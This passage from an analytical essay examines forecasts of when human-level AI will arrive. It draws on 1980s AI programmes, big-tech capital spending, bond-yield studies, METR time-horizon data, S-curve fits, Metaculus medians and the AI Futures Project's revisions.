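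DARPA's planners promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. In 1984 senior AI researchers publicly warned against overselling the field. In 1985 DARPA's vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a simple road, but shadows and changes in light could still cause it to make errors. That year the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems were clever programming rather than a route to intelligence, and he cut the AI budget sharply.

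The Japanese government, by contrast, funded its project until the planned end in 1992 and then added a short extension. The largest machines exceeded 100 million inferences a second, reaching the lower end of the target. The ability to hold a conversation and translate as people do was supposed to come with that speed, but the machines could do neither. Few customers wanted them, because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap.

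In both Britain and the United States, well-informed people grew doubtful before funders made their largest cuts. Anyone who took continued funding as evidence for a predicted date would have learned about the trouble late.

### AGI in pitches and contracts

In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. He replied that the company had no idea, but that it had made a "soft promise to investors" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. Merchant argues that AGI then became a story for raising money, and that a decade of very low interest rates had made investors used to backing grand plans without a working business.

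The argument about interest rates explains OpenAI's early years better than it explains the boom that began with ChatGPT in late 2022, when American interest rates were rising quickly. Merchant points out that technology companies had gone years without a major new kind of product, and that cryptocurrencies and virtual worlds had just disappointed investors. Higher rates may have ended many weaker projects and left AI as the one that still seemed big enough to fund.

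On its website, OpenAI also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed. Anthropic made a more conventional case in a 2023 investor pitch, arguing that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This prediction gave investors a reason to spend immediately, although its dates were for a lead over competitors and not for the arrival of AGI.

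Under Microsoft's early agreement with OpenAI, its licence didn't cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Under a new agreement in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, but Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

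These terms don't show when either company expected AGI. Microsoft could protect itself against an early arrival that it thought unlikely, just as a homeowner can insure a house against fire without expecting one. The fixed year of 2032 made it less important for the companies to agree on when AGI would arrive.

### Capital spending in 2026

The largest technology companies now spend far more on AI than any government programme of the 1980s did. Most of it is capital spending, on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year.

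The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. The cash figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | Planned 2026 spending, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
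| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |

The companies used to pay for such investments easily with cash from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2025 they brought in $144 billion more from operations than they spent on capital, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish finance site. A year later that surplus had shrunk to $1.3 billion, and Alphabet and Meta had stopped buying back their own shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave a cash shortfall of about $163 billion.

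The companies will therefore rely more on lenders and new shareholders, who can refuse to fund them. After the third-quarter results, the four lost about $900 billion in market value in a day. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) interprets this as the first time since ChatGPT's release that investors weighed the cost of AI capital against the return. But Alphabet, which fell the most, had also reported slower growth in search revenue, so AI spending wasn't the only reason for the sell-off.

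Revenue at the AI developers has also grown quickly. When Merchant wrote in 2024, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $3.4 billion and Anthropic expected $850 million for the year. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, and Anthropic's had grown to several billion by then. Annualised figures scale recent sales up to a full year, so neither company had necessarily earned that much in twelve months.

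### Could customers explain the spending?

Today's spending might not depend on a predicted arrival date. Cloud companies may be building data centres because demand exceeds their capacity, as a hotel chain builds more hotels when its rooms are full. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft to demand for AI. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also describes demand as "hot", though she calls the spending "monstrous". Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year to about $31 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Alphabet says customers want more data-centre capacity than it can supply.

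A rough calculation suggests how much spending this demand can support. The two cloud businesses together took in about $28.5 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier, so their combined quarterly revenue grew by an average of about $7 billion each quarter. Alphabet and Amazon spent about $127 billion on capital in the quarter. To recover that over five years, they would need about $6.4 billion a quarter from the investment, not counting the cost of electricity, staff or interest.

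Revenue was therefore growing just fast enough to pay for the equipment, leaving little to run it. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because much of the equipment wasn't in use yet, buildings last longer than five years, and Amazon also builds warehouses. Customer demand can explain much of the spending, but the companies depend on that demand continuing to grow.

Some of the demand also depends on beliefs about AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic are large cloud customers, and they pay partly with investors' money. If those investors are betting on AGI, the cloud companies record some of the money from that bet as ordinary sales.

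*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses technology companies' investment to infer what they expect from AI, assuming they understand their own business. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their investment. In their model, the investment planned up to 2027 makes sense if the AI sector becomes about 2.7 times as productive. They then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Depending on how many jumps occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030 and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy.

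Even the low end describes an enormous industry, but it doesn't require machines that can do nearly everything people do. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* adds that the beliefs that would make the spending rational may still be wrong. Companies might also overbuild because each fears losing a race, in which case the model overstates the productivity they expect.

### Do bond investors believe the dates?

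Bond prices can indicate what people outside the AI industry believe about AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so interest rates go up.

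The simplest version of the argument is a formula:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and δ is the yearly risk that everyone dies. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and the extinction risk is zero, the real interest rate is 3%.

Chow and colleagues define transformative growth as more than 30% a year. Suppose investors are certain that 30% growth will begin in twenty years. Average growth over the next thirty years would then be about 11.3%, and the thirty-year interest rate should be about 12.3%. If investors are unsure, a bond's price is the average of its prices in the two possible futures, weighted by the probability of each future.

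| Chance that 30% growth begins in twenty years | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of an early arrival, but they are almost no help in judging whether investors see a one in ten chance of it.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, thirty-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded about 1.5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. By 2026 the yield was about 2.7%, but government borrowing and the data-centre boom could have raised it without any change in beliefs about AGI. The yield was also still below the 3% that the formula gives without transformative AI, so the level of rates is a poor guide to those beliefs.

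Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional growth forecasts from up to 89 countries. On average, real rates rose by about half a point for each percentage point increase in expected growth, but growth expectations accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, so applying their result to a jump in growth from 2% to 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data.

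Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge an exception along these lines. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, extra money stays valuable even to the rich, so they may keep saving.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested how investors react to news by examining American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They also found that the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the dates and later around the other 13.

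Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases that had brought the Metaculus date closer. To check for coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. Random dates would produce an effect this large less than 1% of the time over the fifteen trading days on either side of a release, and 4% of the time over the thirty on either side. These figures account for the number of bonds they tested. Around the other 13 releases, they found no effect distinguishable from chance.

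The result is still fragile, and leaving out two or three releases can make it statistically insignificant. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the period, so the windows overlap heavily and the effects of different releases have to be separated statistically. Share prices, including Nvidia's, a chip maker, showed no consistent reaction. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also found that yields moved in the opposite direction after developers released open models, which anyone can download, so the effect of AI releases as a whole may be smaller.

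Yields also fell on news of faster progress, although the theory of Chow and colleagues predicts a rise. Under a standard economic model, the fall would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made extinction or unlimited abundance seem less likely. Either would be an odd response to a release that made forecasters expect AGI sooner.

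Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a paper by Caleb Maresca that models an economy where AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains in such an economy may go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Other households expect to have less to spend in future, so they save more and buy safe bonds.

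If the same belief can push yields up or down, we can't infer from yields what arrival date investors expect. The reactions to new models do suggest that bond investors treat AI progress as news about the whole economy. But they could react that way without expecting human-level AI by 2030, for instance because they fear that much less capable systems will soon replace many office workers.

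## Did AI progress flatten in 2024 and 2025, and what did forecasters do?

Between November 2024 and the end of 2025, many people who followed AI closely concluded that its rapid progress was ending. First, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters then reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, thought the gains from training ever larger models on text had levelled off.

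OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, and in April it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API. GPT-5 followed in August. Sam Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it colder than GPT-4o and not obviously smarter. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In December *MIT Technology Review* ran a series called "Hype Correction".

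Some doubters soon changed their minds. According to Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about ten years away. In December, Karpathy tried the latest coding agents and wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored". His change of mind was about programming tools, though, and Twyman doesn't mention a new date for AGI. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, decided early in 2026 that AI was in a slump, then publicly reversed himself.

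GPT-5 also looked like a small advance to people who had already used o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its time horizon measure, gives o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes, compared with more than two hours for GPT-5. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was at least thirtyfold in 29 months.

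### What slowed and what took over

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage is called pre-training, and until about 2023 most progress came from doing more of it. Each further gain costs much more than the last, and good text is limited. The late-2024 reports of a slowdown were about pre-training and seem to have been broadly right. GPT-4.5 was a very large pre-trained model, yet it scored below the reasoning model o1 on Epoch AI's index.

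By then developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems that a computer can check, often in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models learn this way to notice mistakes and try again, so they also use more computing power on each question. At first reinforcement learning used only a small fraction as much computing power as pre-training, so developers could increase it tenfold without new data centres. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.5 at hard problems, yet Epoch AI estimated that it took less computing power to train.

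Epoch AI's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Someone who watched only pre-training would have seen a plateau while AI as a whole was improving faster. But tenfold increases in reinforcement learning will become expensive once it uses as much computing power as pre-training. Progress in reasoning could then level off too, and AI progress as a whole would level off with it unless developers found another method.

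### Why an S-curve is hard to recognise early

Anyone who suspects this has to look for the bend in an S-curve before it becomes obvious. An S-curve with ceiling K, early growth rate r and midpoint m has the formula

S(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Long before the midpoint, it is almost identical to the exponential curve

E(t) = K × exp(r(t − m))

Dividing the first by the second gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(t − m))), which equals 1 − S/K. The S-curve's percentage shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling. Its growth rate is lower than the exponential's by the same percentage.

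| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from exponential | Growth rate, compared with the start | Time left until midpoint, if early growth doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 46 months |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 22 months |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 11 months |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An observer would have to detect a 10% shortfall to get almost two years' warning of the midpoint, and METR's estimates are not nearly that precise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. Even at the midpoint, the shortfall is 50%, which puts the curve only one doubling behind schedule. A company could cause the same shortfall by delaying a release for seven months.

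The ceiling is also unknown, because a time horizon, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum. METR wanted such a measure because benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long trend, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. METR combined tasks that take people a few seconds with others that take experts eight hours, and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster who expects this growth to level off has to estimate the ceiling from the slowdown itself.

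### A forecast made from S-curves

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania first fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by this fit the fastest growth was already over.

They then built a model with two technologies:

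horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what an AI model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" counts only for AI models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The base curve reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024, within weeks of the reports about Orion. The projected midpoint of the reasoning curve was 6 June 2026. The overall projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

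Ge and colleagues also proved that when several technologies multiply one another's effects and their S-curves have evenly spaced midpoints, the product can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. A trend that looks steady may therefore depend on a series of breakthroughs, and would end if they stopped. This is a good point even if the paper's dates are wrong. However, the simplified model in the proof fits AI's recent history poorly. Its growth slows each time a technology levels off, whereas METR found signs that growth had sped up since 2024.

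The single S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But this comparison is biased towards the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They fitted their curve to the time horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. Without logarithms, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the curve. Only five of the 15 models came out in 2025. An S-curve also has one more adjustable number than an exponential, and nobody tested either curve on models it hadn't been fitted to.

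### The models that came next

o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in April 2025, so a curve that reaches half its ceiling that June implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. METR had already published an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025. The estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself.

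METR's next results were much harder to reconcile with it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached at least 16 hours. These results also contradicted the two-technology model, months before it was due to level off. Doubling the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max every seven months gives less than six hours by July 2026. Both the exponential and the two-technology model would have projected roughly that figure, so Mythos Preview had nearly three times the projected horizon, several months early.

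METR had meanwhile enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, and it attributes most of the resulting changes in older models' scores to the new tasks and to random variation (METR, 2026). Scores from before and after the change are therefore only roughly comparable, but Opus 4.5's score rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the Pennsylvania paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually level off, but objects that people assume this will happen at about the time of their analysis. This criticism is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who said they didn't intend a rigorous forecast and wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. In one sense they succeeded, since the seven-month doubling also failed.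 But they called a plateau "highly plausible", and the first models that could be used to test their curves landed far above them.

### Solar panels and birth rates

The second item in Alexander's list is forecasts of solar power. A chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra compares the solar capacity added worldwide each year with projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* (Alexander misnames the publisher). Year after year, the *Outlook* showed annual additions staying near their latest level or falling, but they kept rising. The agency has a partial defence, because its scenarios show what would happen under governments' existing or announced policies. Still, a reader who treated them as forecasts would have underestimated annual additions for many years.

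In the third example, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that declines in countries' birth rates would soon slow. Alexander thinks this may finally have happened in South Korea, but birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still dropping. In both cases, the expected flattening moved later by about a year for every year that passed, a slip rate of 1. Forecasters can postpone the predicted end of a trend, just as Elon Musk postponed the predicted arrival of self-driving cars.

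Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. His essay also includes the airspeed record, a trend that did end. More usefully, he asks anyone who expects AI to level off to explain why, using estimates of data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, instead of pointing out that all growth ends eventually. For people without such a model, he offers a rule of thumb based on how long the trend has already lasted. Ge and colleagues did give a reason, which concerned reasoning, but they based their dates on the shape of the curve, not on how much further developers could take reinforcement learning.

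### What METR's chart can show

The results that contradicted the S-curves are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people reduces a model's odds of success by the same factor. Nguyen and Fithian allowed that factor to vary with task length. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

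They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their estimates predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method did, on all 12 measures of accuracy.

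These corrections don't reveal a hidden plateau. Nguyen and Fithian state that they don't challenge the exponential growth. Most of their corrections affect models of GPT-4's generation, and the different methods nearly agree for the strongest models. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their time horizons, the rescaled values fell almost exactly on METR's original points. METR's chart may therefore show the growth in ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

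The task lengths are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR relied on an expert's estimate because it had no valid timing of people doing the work. According to a research note by METR (2026), correcting for errors in task lengths might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. For Opus 4.6, a 30% cut would leave a horizon of about eight hours, and a 60% cut would leave nearly five. Both figures are above the ceiling of the single S-curve.

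Time horizons also apply only to the kind of work METR tests, which is mostly software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Progress could level off in one of these areas without affecting the main chart.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Once a model solves most of those, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and Mythos Preview's result was already at the 16-hour limit. The tasks therefore can't show whether growth levelled off after the spring of 2026, as the two-technology model had predicted. In its November update, though, METR found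 that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### Were 2024 and 2025 slow years?

METR's investigation of Anthropic, also published in November, gives some support to people who found 2025 disappointing. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capabilities index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was only a recovery.

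This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that the best models improved faster after April 2024 than before. The difference may be because Epoch AI follows whichever company is ahead. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out five months before Anthropic's, so Anthropic's progress could have been slow while the best models overall were improving quickly. In any case, slower growth than in 2026 isn't a plateau.

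### A date that moved away while AI improved

Forecasters on Metaculus nevertheless moved one of their dates later. The median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and August 2028 eleven months later, a slip rate of about 1.5. The median then moved sharply earlier. The table gives the medians from saved copies of the site, including those for a more demanding question about "general AI", which also requires skill with a robot.

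| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | Predicted wait | General AI | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | n/a | n/a |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

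From October 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for the harder milestone moved earlier, while the date for the easier one, weakly general AI, moved later. This suggests that something particular to the easier question caused its delay, rather than a general loss of confidence in AI.

An earlier wording of the Metaculus question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires less than its name suggests. A single system must pass four tests. It must convince judges in a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs. It must score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. It must also learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari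 game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

By February 2026, three of these had arguably been met. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a count by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, that leaves only the Atari game. However, he credits each success to a different model, while the question requires one system to do everything. He may also be too generous in counting the Turing test, which *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considers the hardest of the four because the judges are actively trying to expose the machine.

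No AI company gains much by meeting the criteria on this list. A developer whose model writes software for paying customers has little reason to teach it a video game from 1984 under a time limit, or to keep SAT papers out of its training data. So the date can slip while AI improves, because nobody organises the demonstration. The wait stayed at about two years from October to July, as we would expect if forecasters were guessing when somebody would bother to organise it.

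Such a median also moves later as time passes, even without bad news. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 January 2026, 25% to dates from then to April 2027, and 25% to dates from then to June 2030. If no qualifying system had appeared by 9 January 2026, the first 25% would drop out. The new median would divide the remaining 75% in half, which would put it between April 2027 and June 2030, probably in 2028. The actual median in June and July 2026 was also in 2028, so the forecasters had moved their date no more than the passing of time would explain.

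This calculation is rough, because many forecasters never update their answers. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus still showed a 25% chance of a date before 23 September, which had already passed. Some of that 25% may be deliberate, since judges could later decide that an existing system had met the terms, and Metaculus would then use the date when the system's abilities became public.

The median moved almost a year earlier between July and October 2026, even though the tests were the same and three more months had passed without a winner. So forecasters must have become more optimistic about AI or about somebody completing the tests. The harder question's median moved two years earlier in the same period, which suggests they became more optimistic about AI in general.

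The rise in 2025 and 2026 was also small compared with earlier changes. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. No system had qualified by the end of that month, so the median had moved too far, though a median leaves a 50% chance of a later arrival.

### The authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and surpass people during 2027. Eight months later the group released a new model. According to 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the group now expected AI to automate programming by May 2031 and become superintelligent by July 2034. These dates were about four years later than before, a slip rate of about six years per year. He explains that the old model relied heavily on AI speeding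 up its own development, while the new one allowed for shortages of electricity and chips and for delays in building data centres.

In February 2026 the group compared its scenario with events. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group judged progress to have been about two thirds as fast as expected and moved its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032. The scenario had allowed about 2.7 years, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At two thirds of the speed, the same progress takes about four years, which gives the spring of 2029, the early end of the new range.

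The group then reversed itself. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this an even chance of happening before 2029. His date moved at least a year earlier in less than three months, a slip rate of minus 4 or below.

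Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by 1.7. Under their own model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, so they had good reason to change the model.

It is less clear how far they should move the date. METR said that Anthropic's overall acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It estimated that AI caused 80% of the extra speed, so at the low end AI alone would make progress only about 1.24 times as fast. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, so the low end of METR's range would hardly have surprised him. Outsiders can't narrow the range much because of Anthropic's redactions.

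Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate for November, gave February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The group also said it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

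The group moved its dates about four years later in 2025 and then years earlier in 2026, largely because it changed its mind about how much AI would speed up AI research. It was clear about what had changed, and it based the second revision on a measurement. Zvi was less impressed. He thinks people at AI companies had been describing this acceleration for some time, and that anyone who changed their view a lot because of the report must have misjudged the situation before.

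### Forecasters who expect to wait longer

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other forecasting questions. The experts' median chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does arrive by then, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80%.

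The institute set a high bar, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. That explains most of the gap between these dates and those for Metaculus's four tests, but not the gap of about two decades with the AI Futures Project, whose milestone is very similar. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

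The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may have changed their predicted dates since then. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. But an expert can underestimate benchmark results and still be right that success on benchmarks won't soon lead to machines that outperform professionals in every office job.

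## When is it reasonable to keep a date after a plateau?

Forecasters should usually move their predicted date for human-level AI later as years pass without its arrival, even if they learn nothing else. How fast the date should move depends on how long they originally thought human-level AI might take. A plateau is further evidence, and its effect on the date depends on how much they relied on the trend that flattened.

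### What waiting alone does to a date

Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year, about 3.4%. The median wait is then 20 years. If ten years pass without its arrival, the yearly chance and the median wait are unchanged, so the predicted date has moved ten years later, a slip rate of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that the time already spent waiting makes no difference to the time remaining only if the chance per unit of time is constant.

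Someone who always says AI is "twenty years away" may be updating correctly if the chance of its arrival is the same each year, because the expected wait then stays the same. A constant chance is a reasonable assumption for a field waiting for an insight that could occur to anybody at any time, but it fits a construction project poorly, because each finished floor brings the building closer to completion.

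Another forecaster might be sure that AI will arrive within 40 years and think each of those years equally likely. The median wait is again 20 years, but after ten years without AI only 30 remain, so the median wait falls to 15. This forecaster expects a shorter wait with each year that AI fails to arrive, which is reasonable only if there was a good reason for the 40-year limit.

A third forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is. It may be easy, with a 10% chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1% chance, and the two seem equally likely. The chance of ten years without success is 35% if the problem is easy and 90% if it is hard, so after ten such years the probability that it is hard rises from 50% to 72%.

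| Belief about the wait | Median wait at the start | Median wait after ten empty years | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in each of 40 years | 20 years | 15 years | 0.5 |
| 3.4% chance every year | 20 years | 20 years | 1 |
| Either 10% or 1% every year | 17 years | 38 years | About 3 |

*A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the same effect in death rates. When some members of a population have a constant high risk of death and others a constant low risk, the average risk falls over time because those at high risk tend to die first. A slip rate above 1, like the rate of about 2 for I. J. Good's dates, can therefore be a sensible response to learning that a problem is hard.

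This defence has limits, because a long run of failures is improbable even if the yearly chance of success stays constant. If AI had always had a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance of seventy years without it since 1956 would be about 9%, which is unlikely but possible. Elon Musk's forecasts of driverless cars are much harder to defend. If "next year" means at least an even chance of success within a year, the chance of ten misses in a row is at most about one in 1,000.

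### Guessing a trend's future from its age

All these calculations start with some belief about the wait. The Lindy rule is for people who have almost none. If something has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within x more years is

x / (T + x)

Setting x equal to T gives 50%, so the median remaining time is the same as the age so far.

While visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott thought of a way to estimate how much longer something will last from its current age, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a paper by the physicist Carlton Caves that criticizes the method. Gott reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so he had an even chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall was eight years old, so it had 24 years left if a quarter of its existence had passed, and less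 than three if three quarters had. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

Scott Alexander recommends this rule of thumb in his Astral Codex Ten essay on failed S-curve forecasts. He dates the current trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The rule therefore gave a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that the trend would end within two more years, and a median end date of 2033.

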